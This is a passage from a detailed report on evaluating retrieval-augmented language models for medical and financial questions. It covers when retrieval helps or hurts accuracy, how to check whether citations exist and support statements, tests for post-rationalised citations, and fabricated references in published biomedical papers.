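|---|---|---|
| A relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| A source the model supplied itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

These differences don't prove that irrelevant passages cause errors, because common conditions are easier both to write about correctly and to find relevant passages about.

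In some individual answers, retrieval appears to have introduced errors. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly called a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned pages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

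Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained a small model on the experts' relevance labels to filter out irrelevant passages. They also had the answering model draft a response, and searched with the draft instead of the original question. The filter classified 32% of passages as relevant when the search used a draft, up from 13%. However, a search based on a wrong draft may find passages that fit the wrong answer.

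The team tested both remedies together on five sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Compared with no retrieval, Llama's accuracy rose by 1.1 to 12 points. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two harder sets and did not improve on the other three.

These gains are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from six settings for the number of passages. Llama's largest gain on any question set was 12 points, but plain retrieval with 32 passages had already provided 9.2 of them. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't show whether a written answer contains fewer false statements.

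### Whether the drops could be chance

GPT-4o's drop from 68% to 62% is a net loss of 12 error-free answers out of 200. Whether chance could explain the drop depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The main text of the paper doesn't give those counts or a significance test.

If 21 answers got worse and nine got better, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If 36 got worse and 24 got better, the net loss would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about 15% of the time. The second case is more plausible because the researchers used a fairly high temperature for GPT-4o, so many answers would have changed between two runs anyway. In that case, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 1.5.

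The smaller drop in correct statements, 1.6 points, is also borderline. Each version of GPT-4o produced roughly 4,000 statements, about 20 per answer. If 4% to 5% of them are false and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

The study therefore suggests that this kind of retrieval is very unlikely to improve GPT-4o's accuracy by much, though it doesn't establish that retrieval made the model less accurate. The first finding matters more to a hospital that is thinking of paying for retrieval.

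Both models date from 2024, and the system searched once and passed on a fixed number of passages. Many current products let the model choose its searches and search more than once. The drops may not occur in such systems, and a newer comparison on medical guidelines suggests the opposite effect.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

In a study by Hassan and colleagues, two medical professionals checked 100 answers and found that retrieval cut factual errors from 35% to 14%. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample this small. The paper doesn't report whether the answers came from its Llama 2 model or a larger one, Falcon, or whether the graders knew which answers used retrieval.

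The design also favoured retrieval. All the training examples included relevant passages, so a model tested without passages faced an unfamiliar task. PubMedQA's questions are based on PubMed abstracts, which the system could search, so it may often have found the abstract a question was based on.

*RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. With that improvement, a model that gets 70% of questions right without retrieval would get about 76% right with it.

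*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with web search off and on. Its medical questions come from published clinical guidelines. Each conversation has three turns, and the model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge model then reads the sources. A claim fails if its reference is wrong or doesn't exist, or if the source doesn't support it.

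On the medical questions, search lowered the failure rate from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. Each result comes from a sample of up to 1,500 claims, so chance can't explain drops this large.

The rates without search are high partly because the models had to recall their references from memory. A true statement with an invented reference counts as a failure, so 85.6% is not the share of Claude's medical claims that were false. The fall to 29.2% with search reflects both better references and better content.

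Fan and colleagues measure bad references and unsupported claims separately in another part of the test, which asks about research papers. With search, the share of Claude's claims with bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's references improved about as much, but sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias.

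Search did not help in every case. With search, GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming tasks rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched. Another model wrote each follow-up question in response to the previous answer, so the second and third questions differed between the two versions. Both models also have successors, which may handle sources better.

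### What separates the cases

The table shows success rates with and without retrieval, which are comparable only within a row. The Mistral and Qwen results come from *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models with four search methods and four document collections. The ranges for these two models cover the four collections.

| Source | Model | What counts as success | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
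|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Sohn and colleagues | GPT-4o | Answer with no factual error | 68% | 62% |
| Kim, Sohn and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Answer with no factual error | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Correct exam answer | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 72B | Correct exam answer | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% |
| Hassan and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, with medical training | Correct answer on PubMedQA | 64.3% | 71.8% |
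| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | Medical claim with a valid, supporting source | 26.0% | 51.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Medical claim with a valid, supporting source | 14.4% | 70.8% |

Retrieval corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so its net effect depends on how many of each there are. If *e* is the error rate without retrieval, *f* the share of errors that retrieval fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

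error rate with retrieval = *e* − *f* × *e* + *b* × (1 − *e*)

Retrieval can make an accurate model worse, because the model has few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. Suppose retrieval fixes 40% of a model's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. An error rate of 40% would fall to 27%, but an error rate of 10% would rise slightly, to 10.5%. GPT-4o followed this pattern in the multiple-choice tests by Kim, Sohn and colleagues. Plain retrieval lowered its accuracy on three question sets where it already scored above 86%.

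A weak model has more errors to correct, but it may not understand the retrieved text well enough to correct them. With retrieval, Mistral 7B scored 3 to 7 points lower on exam questions in the tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), retrieval from textbooks did not significantly improve either of two models with 4 billion parameters. But replacing the general model, Gemma 3, with its medically trained counterpart, MedGemma, raised accuracy by 6.8 points.

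Nourbakhsh and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, and retrieval usually changed the scores on these by no more than a point or two. The scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. An answer with a wrong dose could match almost perfectly, so this part of the study provides little evidence about hallucinations.

A search of all of Wikipedia can return an article about a comic-book villain when the question is about a plant. A collection of approved clinical guidelines avoids that error, but a small collection leaves more questions without an answer. Fan and colleagues searched the open web and still found large gains, probably in part because they had written their questions from guidelines that were available online. Retrieval depends most on whether the collection contains the answer and whether the search can find it. An evaluator can check both by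 hand for a sample of real questions before testing any model.

Exam questions mostly cover settled knowledge, which a large model has probably seen many times in training. Retrieval should help more with recent changes, such as a blood pressure threshold revised last month. Kim, Sohn and colleagues cite an earlier test in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. The comparisons in the table hardly test this advantage. Even the guidelines behind the *HalluHard* questions were all public before 2023. A hospital that wants retrieval mainly to keep answers up to date should write questions about recent changes and report those results separately.

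### Finding the right disclosure in a filing

A model's training data can't include quarterly results published after the model was trained, so a system has to use retrieval to answer questions about them. Filings are hard to search, though, because companies repeat almost the same text every year. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025) describes how these near-duplicates mislead ordinary search. Its proposed system first chooses the right documents, then looks for passages inside them.

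In *FinRank*, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) measured the problem directly, using 1,185 questions they wrote by hand about the 10-K and 10-Q filings of 22 companies. They recorded the passages that support each answer, along with passages that a system could easily mistake for them. These misleading passages came from elsewhere in the same filing, from another period, or from a similar company. For the question about the manufacturer's 2025 revenue, one would be the matching paragraph from the 2024 filing.

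When a search tool based on a 7-billion-parameter model was run on the full collection, its top ten results included only 44.8% of the supporting passages. Much smaller vector models beat BM25, a standard keyword search method, by at most 3.5 points, but one adapted for finance scored 9.7 points below it. A tool sold for financial text may therefore not search filings better than plain keyword matching.

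In another test, systems had to pick which of two passages supported the answer. Their accuracy was 13 to 20.5 points lower when the wrong passage was chosen to be confusing than when it was chosen at random. A company that tests its search tool with random wrong passages will therefore overestimate how well the tool works.

Some developers now use agentic retrieval, in which the model plans several searches and decides after each round whether it needs more. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, describe a system of this kind called FinAgent-RAG. Suppose the investor asks how the manufacturer's operating margin changed between fiscal 2024 and 2025. The system would go through these steps:

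1. It splits the question into searches for four figures (operating income and revenue for each year) and a calculation.
2. It runs the searches, combining keywords with vectors. Each table row in its index carries the column headings, so a revenue figure doesn't lose its year.
3. It writes a short computer program to calculate the two margins, 11.0% and 12.0%, and the difference of one percentage point.
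4. It checks the answer against the passages. If a figure is missing or looks wrong, it rewrites the searches and starts another round.

Shu and colleagues also trained the search tool on pairs of easily confused passages. The passages in a pair might differ in period, measure, company, or level of detail, such as a division instead of the whole company. This training raised the share of relevant passages in the top five by 9.7 points over a general vector search.

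The full system answered between 75% and 78% of questions correctly on three financial benchmarks, 5.6 to 9.3 points better than the strongest alternative. That alternative also searched repeatedly, so the gain must come largely from other parts of the design. The calculation step was clearly one of them, because having the model write programs removed 88% of the arithmetic mistakes, which had made up 38.8% of the basic system's errors. The most common remaining problem was extracting the wrong data.

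In *FinSAgent* (2026), several agents plan their searches around the structure and vocabulary of the filings instead of relying on the user's wording. The system outperformed its competitors on five benchmarks, and users preferred it in a randomised online trial with 1,000 ratings. The benchmark results are more informative about accuracy, because few users will notice when a figure comes from the wrong year.

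### When the right passage is not enough

Even with the right pages in front of them, models made errors on FinanceBench and in the test by Nandula.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested retrieval on 100 research questions with yes, no or maybe answers. They chose questions that a judge model had confirmed could be answered from the retrieved text. With passages from a keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, went from 38% to 35%.

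When the researchers then mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score fell from 66% to 26%, well below its score with no documents. The test had only 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but a 40-point fall is far larger than that. Adding extra passages in case they help can do harm, at least with models of that generation.

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a question and answer from each of 5,543 medical textbook passages. Medically trained annotators compared the question-answer pairs with the passages and flagged 1,090 pairs (19.7%) as hallucinations. Nearly all the pairs looked relevant to general practice, so the hallucinated ones did not stand out.

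The 19.7% hallucination rate may be a poor estimate of how often the model would get a user's question wrong, because the model wrote the questions as well as the answers, and the definition of hallucination also covered irrelevant content and failure to follow instructions.

The rate of flags also varied widely by question format. The published counts work out to about 43 flags per 100 list questions and 32 per 100 multiple-choice questions, but only 12 per 100 for the other five formats combined. List and multiple-choice questions need believable wrong options as well as a right answer, and some of these flags may be for faulty options. The rate of 12 per 100 is probably closer to the error rate for ordinary answers, but it still means frequent mistakes even with the source text supplied.

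Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests the same skill with documents of up to about 20,000 words, including medical and financial ones. The model receives a document and a request, and must answer from the document alone. Judge models first reject answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well with safe but useless replies. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer. The score therefore measures faithfulness to the document rather than factual accuracy.

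FACTS Grounding is now part of a wider Google benchmark for factual accuracy. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Google model topped that benchmark's leaderboard. Google keeps some questions private and accepts models from other companies, which reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove it.

### When the evidence is missing

The search found nothing relevant for nearly a third of the questions in the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues. A cautious system would report this or at least warn the user, but answering anyway was a common error in the Korean field test.

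*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) distinguishes passages that are only relevant from those that contain enough information for a definite answer. A paragraph about the manufacturer's 2024 revenue is relevant to a question about 2025 but not sufficient to answer it. The paper found that adding documents made models abstain less, even when the documents were insufficient. One possible reason is that text on the right subject makes a guess look well founded.

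Retrieval can therefore increase the number of both right and wrong answers. Accuracy alone would not show the increase in wrong answers.

Joren and colleagues propose selective answering. One model classifies the passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and the system combines that label with the answering model's confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. This raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2% to 10%.

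The system needs both signals because models often answer correctly from insufficient passages, by filling the gap from memory. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and finds sufficient passages for 700 of them. It answers 90% of those correctly, and 40% of the other 300:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |
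| Decline whenever the passages are insufficient | 630 | 70 | 300 | 10% |
| Also answer the 100 insufficient cases with the highest confidence, 80 of them correctly | 710 | 90 | 200 | 11% |

The strict policy prevents 180 wrong answers but also 120 right ones. Adding confidence brings back 80 of the right answers and only 20 of the wrong ones. A hospital might still prefer the strict policy for questions about doses and use the combined one for general information. The actual numbers will depend on how well the first model judges sufficiency and how closely the second model's confidence tracks its accuracy, so developers have to measure both on their own questions.

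Systems that search repeatedly also need a way to abstain. FinAgent-RAG stops after a set number of rounds and, in the published procedure, returns its latest answer even if that answer failed the system's own check. This does not lower its score on a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining, but an investor who asks something the filings do not answer would receive a number the system had already rejected.

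## Checking whether the citations support the answer

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's system when to start drug treatment for high blood pressure, and why. The system adds links to the hospital's guideline automatically, but it lets the model write out its own references to published research. The answer contains four statements, each with a citation:

| | Statement | Citation |
|---|---|---|
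| 1 | Drug treatment should start at a systolic pressure of 140. | The hospital's guideline |
| 2 | In patients over 80, it should start at 150. | The hospital's guideline |
| 3 | Drug treatment lowers the risk of stroke. | A clinical trial |
| 4 | Two in five patients need a second drug within a year. | A review article |

An evaluator can check whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the statement it is cited for, and whether the model used it to write that statement. A database search can show that a source exists, but someone has to read the source to judge whether it supports the statement. To find out whether the model used the source, evaluators usually have to run the model again with altered passages, so they check this less often.

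### Does the source exist?

Software can look up a reference's title, authors, journal and year in databases such as PubMed. In the example, no database lists the review article cited for statement 4, so that citation fails this check. The statement may still be true, but the doctor can't confirm it from the reference.

References that models write from memory often fail this check because the sources are made up. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) cites earlier studies in which 30% to 69% of the biomedical references written by language models did not exist.

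The format of the citation makes a large difference. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions from memory under seven citation instructions. Five required a standard reference style, one required the article's PubMed number, and one required its DOI, an identifier that publishers assign. They then used software to check whether each citation matched an article in PubMed.

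Software matched 61% to 83% of the citations in the NLM, AMA and Vancouver styles, which are common in medicine, to PubMed records, but only 45% to 50% of those in the APA and MLA styles. Most of the DOIs were invalid. A failed match doesn't prove that the model invented the source, because PubMed omits many books, reports and websites. The software may also parse some styles better than others.

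Every PubMed number led to an article. PubMed assigns numbers in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to an article. For a claim about emollients (moisturising creams), GPT-5 gave the number of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery. A hospital that asked for PubMed numbers and checked only that they existed would find no fabricated citations.

With web search, models seem to invent far fewer references. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with search turned on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems with 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The reviews averaged about 30 references each, so a typical GPT-5.5 review would have three or four bad references, and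 a typical Claude or Gemini review about nine.

Only 0.6% of the problem references were fabricated. In 77%, the PubMed number was real but belonged to an unrelated article. Yesil Science calls these misattributions, but the written reference may still name the right article, and a reader could then find the evidence by searching for the title.

The researchers seem to have compared the references with PubMed's records rather than with the sentences that cited them. If so, a correctly numbered article would pass even if it didn't support the sentence citing it, and the share of unsupported statements could be well above 11.5%.

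Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are as prone to errors as niche ones, because the difference between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.052). This is a weak basis for the conclusion, because the P value is very close to the usual cut-off for significance. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time.

Much of this checking can be automated. Shin and colleagues tested a language-model checker on 270 references that experts had already judged. It flagged 60 of the 62 problem references, including every fabrication and every wrong number. It also wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good references, a specificity of 98.6%. Because the test included only 62 problem references, the true detection rate could be as low as 89%.

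Finished products vary widely, so anyone buying one should test it separately. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (2026) compares six medical AI research systems, whose rates of hallucinated references ranged from 2.9% to 36.8%.

A citation can link to a different source from the one it names, and the linked page can still contain the information. In *Prompt matters*, which evaluates chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers sorted citations into four groups, including one for this case. Evaluators should therefore record separately whether the named source exists and whether the linked page supports the answer.

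### Does the source support the statement?

A grader who reads the source can decide that it supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The citation for statement 3 is a misattribution, even though the statement is true. The cited trial is real and measured strokes in people with high blood pressure, but every patient took one of the two drugs being compared, so it can't show that drug treatment is better than no treatment.

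In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to check whether the sources that models cite support their medical answers. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments supported the findings.

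Unless GPT-4o's answers were very short, the two figures suggest that its unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. One likely reason is that several statements often share a source, so a single badly chosen page can leave them all unsupported.

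GPT-4o is long out of date, but HalluHard found the same problem in the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the citations they had matched to PubMed supported the claims they were attached to. Their grader, a small model called Med-V1, compared each claim with the cited article's title and abstract and gave a score from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement). They counted any claim that scored 0 or lower as a hallucination.

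| What the model had to cite | Citations matched to a PubMed article | GPT-4o: matched citations without support | GPT-5: matched citations without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference in one of five standard styles | 45% to 83% | 43% to 56% | 45% to 53% |
| A PubMed number | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| A DOI | A minority | Over 80% | 48% |

Citations given as PubMed numbers were the most likely to refer to a real paper but the least likely to support the claim. In the standard citation styles, fewer than half of the claims would pass both checks, even with the best match rate and the best support rate combined.

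GPT-5 made many more claims than GPT-4o, but its citations were not much more reliable. Its answers averaged 19 to 36 claims, depending on the citation format, and at most 8.3 of these had support. Human experts averaged 10.3 claims per answer to the same questions.

The rates of unsupported citations are probably too high, because the grader was given only titles and abstracts. If a paper reports a side effect in a table but not in its abstract, a claim about that side effect would count as a hallucination. Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on citations in published clinical guidelines and found at least partial support for only 54% of them. By the standard they used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, the other 46% would be hallucinations. It is unlikely that nearly half the citations in clinical guidelines are wrong, so much of the 43% to 56% in the table may also come from judging by abstracts.

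The grader also makes mistakes. On the dataset that supplied the 40 questions, Med-V1's verdicts matched the human labels for 74.8% of claims, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5.

People also find it hard to judge whether a source supports a claim. Three annotators with biomedical training each assessed 100 pairs of claims and articles, then agreed on consensus verdicts. Their individual verdicts matched the consensus in only 73, 75 and 78 cases, even though there were just three options (support, contradiction or neither).

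Med-V1 and the human labels sometimes disagree because a claim has several parts. One claim in the dataset says that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but its source discusses only two of them. Med-V1 classified this as partial agreement, while the human label was neutral. Splitting the claim into one claim per treatment would resolve the disagreement, since the source would support two of the claims and not the other two.

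Evaluators also need to check for statements without citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has several citations for the book's title, which the user already knew, but none for the claim that the coma lasted three months.

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statements. Citation recall is the share of all statements that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer has ten statements, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their statements. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Both measures are needed because a system that cited a source only for the statement easiest to support could have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

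### Citing a single cell in a filing

Few people will search a whole 10-K to check one number, so a useful financial citation identifies the page, the table and the cell. For the manufacturer's operating margin, it could look like this:

| | Operating income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 10-K for fiscal 2025 | 10-K for fiscal 2025 |
| Page and table | Page 58, income statement | Page 58, income statement |
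| Row | Operating income | Revenue |
| Column | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
| Value and unit | 504,000, in thousands of dollars | 4,200,000, in thousands of dollars |
| Calculation | 504,000 / 4,200,000 = 12.0% | |

Software can confirm that the cited cell exists and contains the stated value, and it can repeat the division. It checks support by comparing the cell's row and column labels with the question. The 11.0% answer, calculated from the wrong year, would cite cells in the fiscal 2024 column, and the 14.0% answer would cite a row labelled "adjusted operating income". Citing only the page would not expose the wrong year, because the 2024 and 2025 columns are side by side.

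For this comparison, the software needs the row label, the column heading and the unit. The unit may appear only once, at the top of the table. The machine-readable tags in US filings can help because each one records a figure's period and unit and, where relevant, the division it belongs to.

Nandula's test gives some idea of how accurate such citations are, although the models did not have to name the column. Even for the most accurate model, about 5% of the answers that passed every check were wrong. Requiring the column heading should let the software catch many wrong-column errors like the one about Bank of America. To catch a model that paired the right heading with the wrong number, the software would also have to look up the cell.

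Even a perfect cell citation can't show whether the company has since restated the figure.

### Did the model use the source?

Statements 1 and 2 in the example cite the hospital's guideline, and the guideline supports both. But the model may have written either one from memory and added the citation afterwards.

The model's training data may contain many sentences that give 140 as the threshold for treatment. When the doctor asks the question, 140 would then be the most probable number, whatever the retrieved passages contain. After writing it, the model has to produce a citation, and it would most likely cite the passage that mentions blood pressure and contains "140". The finished sentence would be identical to one from a model that had taken the threshold from the guideline.

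Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. They call a citation post-rationalised if it fails the third condition, even if it meets the first two.

A model that answers from memory instead of from the guideline it cites may give a wrong answer when the guideline changes. While the guideline's threshold is 140, this doesn't matter, because a doctor who opens the guideline will find that number there. But if the hospital loads a new edition with a threshold of 130, the model may go on answering 140, and its citation will then be wrong. A test of support on the old edition would not detect this risk. Wallat and colleagues add that support itself can be hard to judge in medicine and law, where documents are complex, so it helps to know whether the model relied on the source.

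*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a model used the passages it was given. The evaluator picks a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the model again. If the answer changes to the false value, the model used the passages; if it keeps the original value, the model relied on memory. The test excludes cases as undetermined if the new answer contains neither value or both, or if the original value appears in the question.

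Suppose the hospital changes 140 to 145 in the passages, but the system still answers 140 and cites the guideline. Statement 1 then came from the model's memory. When the hospital changes 150 to 155, the system answers 155, so statement 2 came from the guideline.

The test may slightly overstate how much a model relies on memory. A model that has seen a threshold of 140 many times might disregard an edited value of 145 because it is unusual, even though it normally follows the passages. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing plausible replacements. Even so, a model that disregards an unexpected number in a guideline may also disregard a real revision.

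Wallat and colleagues tested whether adding words from an answer to another source would change which source the model cited. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents, and had it answer real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again, leaving the original source unchanged. If the model had chosen its citation because of the passage's content, the added phrase should make no difference.

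The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase. The 57% would be between 36% and 40% of all cases.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

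Adding four words to a relevant passage that the answer had not cited moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are lower than those for Command R+, possibly because of the different model, the choice of phrase or the stricter scoring.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were about as easy to move as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more.

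The study also ran the same altered set of passages without the planted words, a control that the original test lacked. This control matters most when the answer already cited the altered passage elsewhere. If any later citation of that passage counts as a sign that the planted words worked, they appear to work 79% to 90% of the time. But the model cited the passage 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited.

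Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions, but their test only measures how often planting four words changes which passage the model cites. A citation that doesn't change may still be post-rationalised if the original passage remains the closest match. The planted words could also change how the model reads the passages, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their own test assumes this does not happen. The result is therefore best used to compare systems.

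**Looking inside the model.** van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the activity of one internal component from one run into the other and measured the change in the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

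score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means copying a single component fully restored the preference for citing, and a score of 0 means copying it had no effect.

No single component of the model controlled the decision to cite. The model first matches a name in the question to the same name in the document. For example, given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, its early layers link the two mentions of "Uganda". Several layers later, this link influences the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be central to that decision, but it was not among the strongest influences.

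Adjusting the model's components could also change its citations while leaving most answers alone. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on accuracy. Weakening components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes in this model.

If financial systems work the same way, matching names would be a poor way to identify the right source, because a company's name appears throughout its filings for every year. But the evidence comes from one small model and simple questions, mostly with a single document. The planted-word tests also used general questions and models that are now old or small. A hospital or bank can get more relevant evidence by changing a few dozen values in its own documents and counting how often the answers change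 to match.

### When the source itself is wrong

Statement 2 has passed all three checks. Suppose, though, that the guideline's threshold of 150 comes from a trial that included nobody over 80. The system has reported the guideline correctly, but the recommendation lacks evidence from patients in that age group.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the adequacy of a source for the user's situation and intended action as a separate question. Adequacy depends on factors such as the study's design and age, the patients it covered and the authority of the institution behind it. A model that accurately cites a small, outdated study would pass every check described so far.

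Jin and colleagues looked for faulty citations in 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source and used Med-V1 to compare each statement with its source's title and abstract. Med-V1 flagged about 2,700 statements, or 5%, as partly or strongly contradicted by the source.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32 as misattributions. The other flags resulted from problems such as badly extracted statements, information missing from the abstract and mistakes by Med-V1. Seventeen of the 32 misattributions concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the small trial it cited found no lasting benefit over that period.

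If 32% of all the flags are correct, about 860 of the 57,000 citations, or 1.5%, contradict the statement they are attached to. Because the annotators reviewed only 100 flags, the total could plausibly be from about 640 to 1,130. The estimate also leaves out contradictions that Med-V1 missed and sources that fail to support the statement without contradicting it. A hospital could run a check like this on guidelines before loading them, but it would need staff to review the flags, since about two-thirds of those the annotators reviewed were false alarms.

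Some published papers cite research that doesn't exist. Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, which contained 97.1 million references with PubMed numbers. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then screened out mismatches that were only differences in formatting, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references.

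The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the rate is rising quickly. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose even faster, from about four to 57, because the average number in each affected paper also increased.

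Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found a precision of 91%. The audit did not measure recall, and it probably missed many fabrications because it excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference included a number anyway.

The audit did not establish the cause either, according to Practical Neurology. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, because the sharp rise began in mid-2024, by which time papers written with the chatbots that spread from late 2022 would have had time to reach publication. But the researchers also considered changes in indexing and more activity by paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake research), according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical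 guidelines, researchers warn*.

Fabricated references were 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, according to The Decoder. Review articles suit retrieval systems because they cover a whole subject in one place. If a system cites a review for a claim that rests on an invented trial, the review exists, supports the claim and may well be where the model found it. Someone would have to check the review's own references to discover the problem.

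Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, and that some of the fake references had already reached systematic reviews that inform patient care. An operator that draws on published research therefore can't rely on retraction notices to identify these papers, and would have to check references itself when adding documents to the collection.

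## Checking claims one by one and rewriting the errors

A system can also check its own draft before the user sees it. It splits the draft into claims, compares each one with retrieved evidence and rewrites those the evidence doesn't support. This removes many errors, but the verifier (the model that judges the claims) misses some and flags some correct claims as wrong. Rewriting a correct claim can make a correct answer wrong.

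### The procedure

Suppose the hospital's system drafts this answer: "Drug treatment should start at a systolic pressure of 130, or at 150 in patients over 80. Two in five patients need a second drug within a year." The hospital's guideline gives thresholds of 140 and 150 and doesn't mention second drugs. The system then goes through these steps:

1. It splits the draft into three claims, each worded so that it makes sense alone.
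2. It searches the guideline separately for evidence on each claim.
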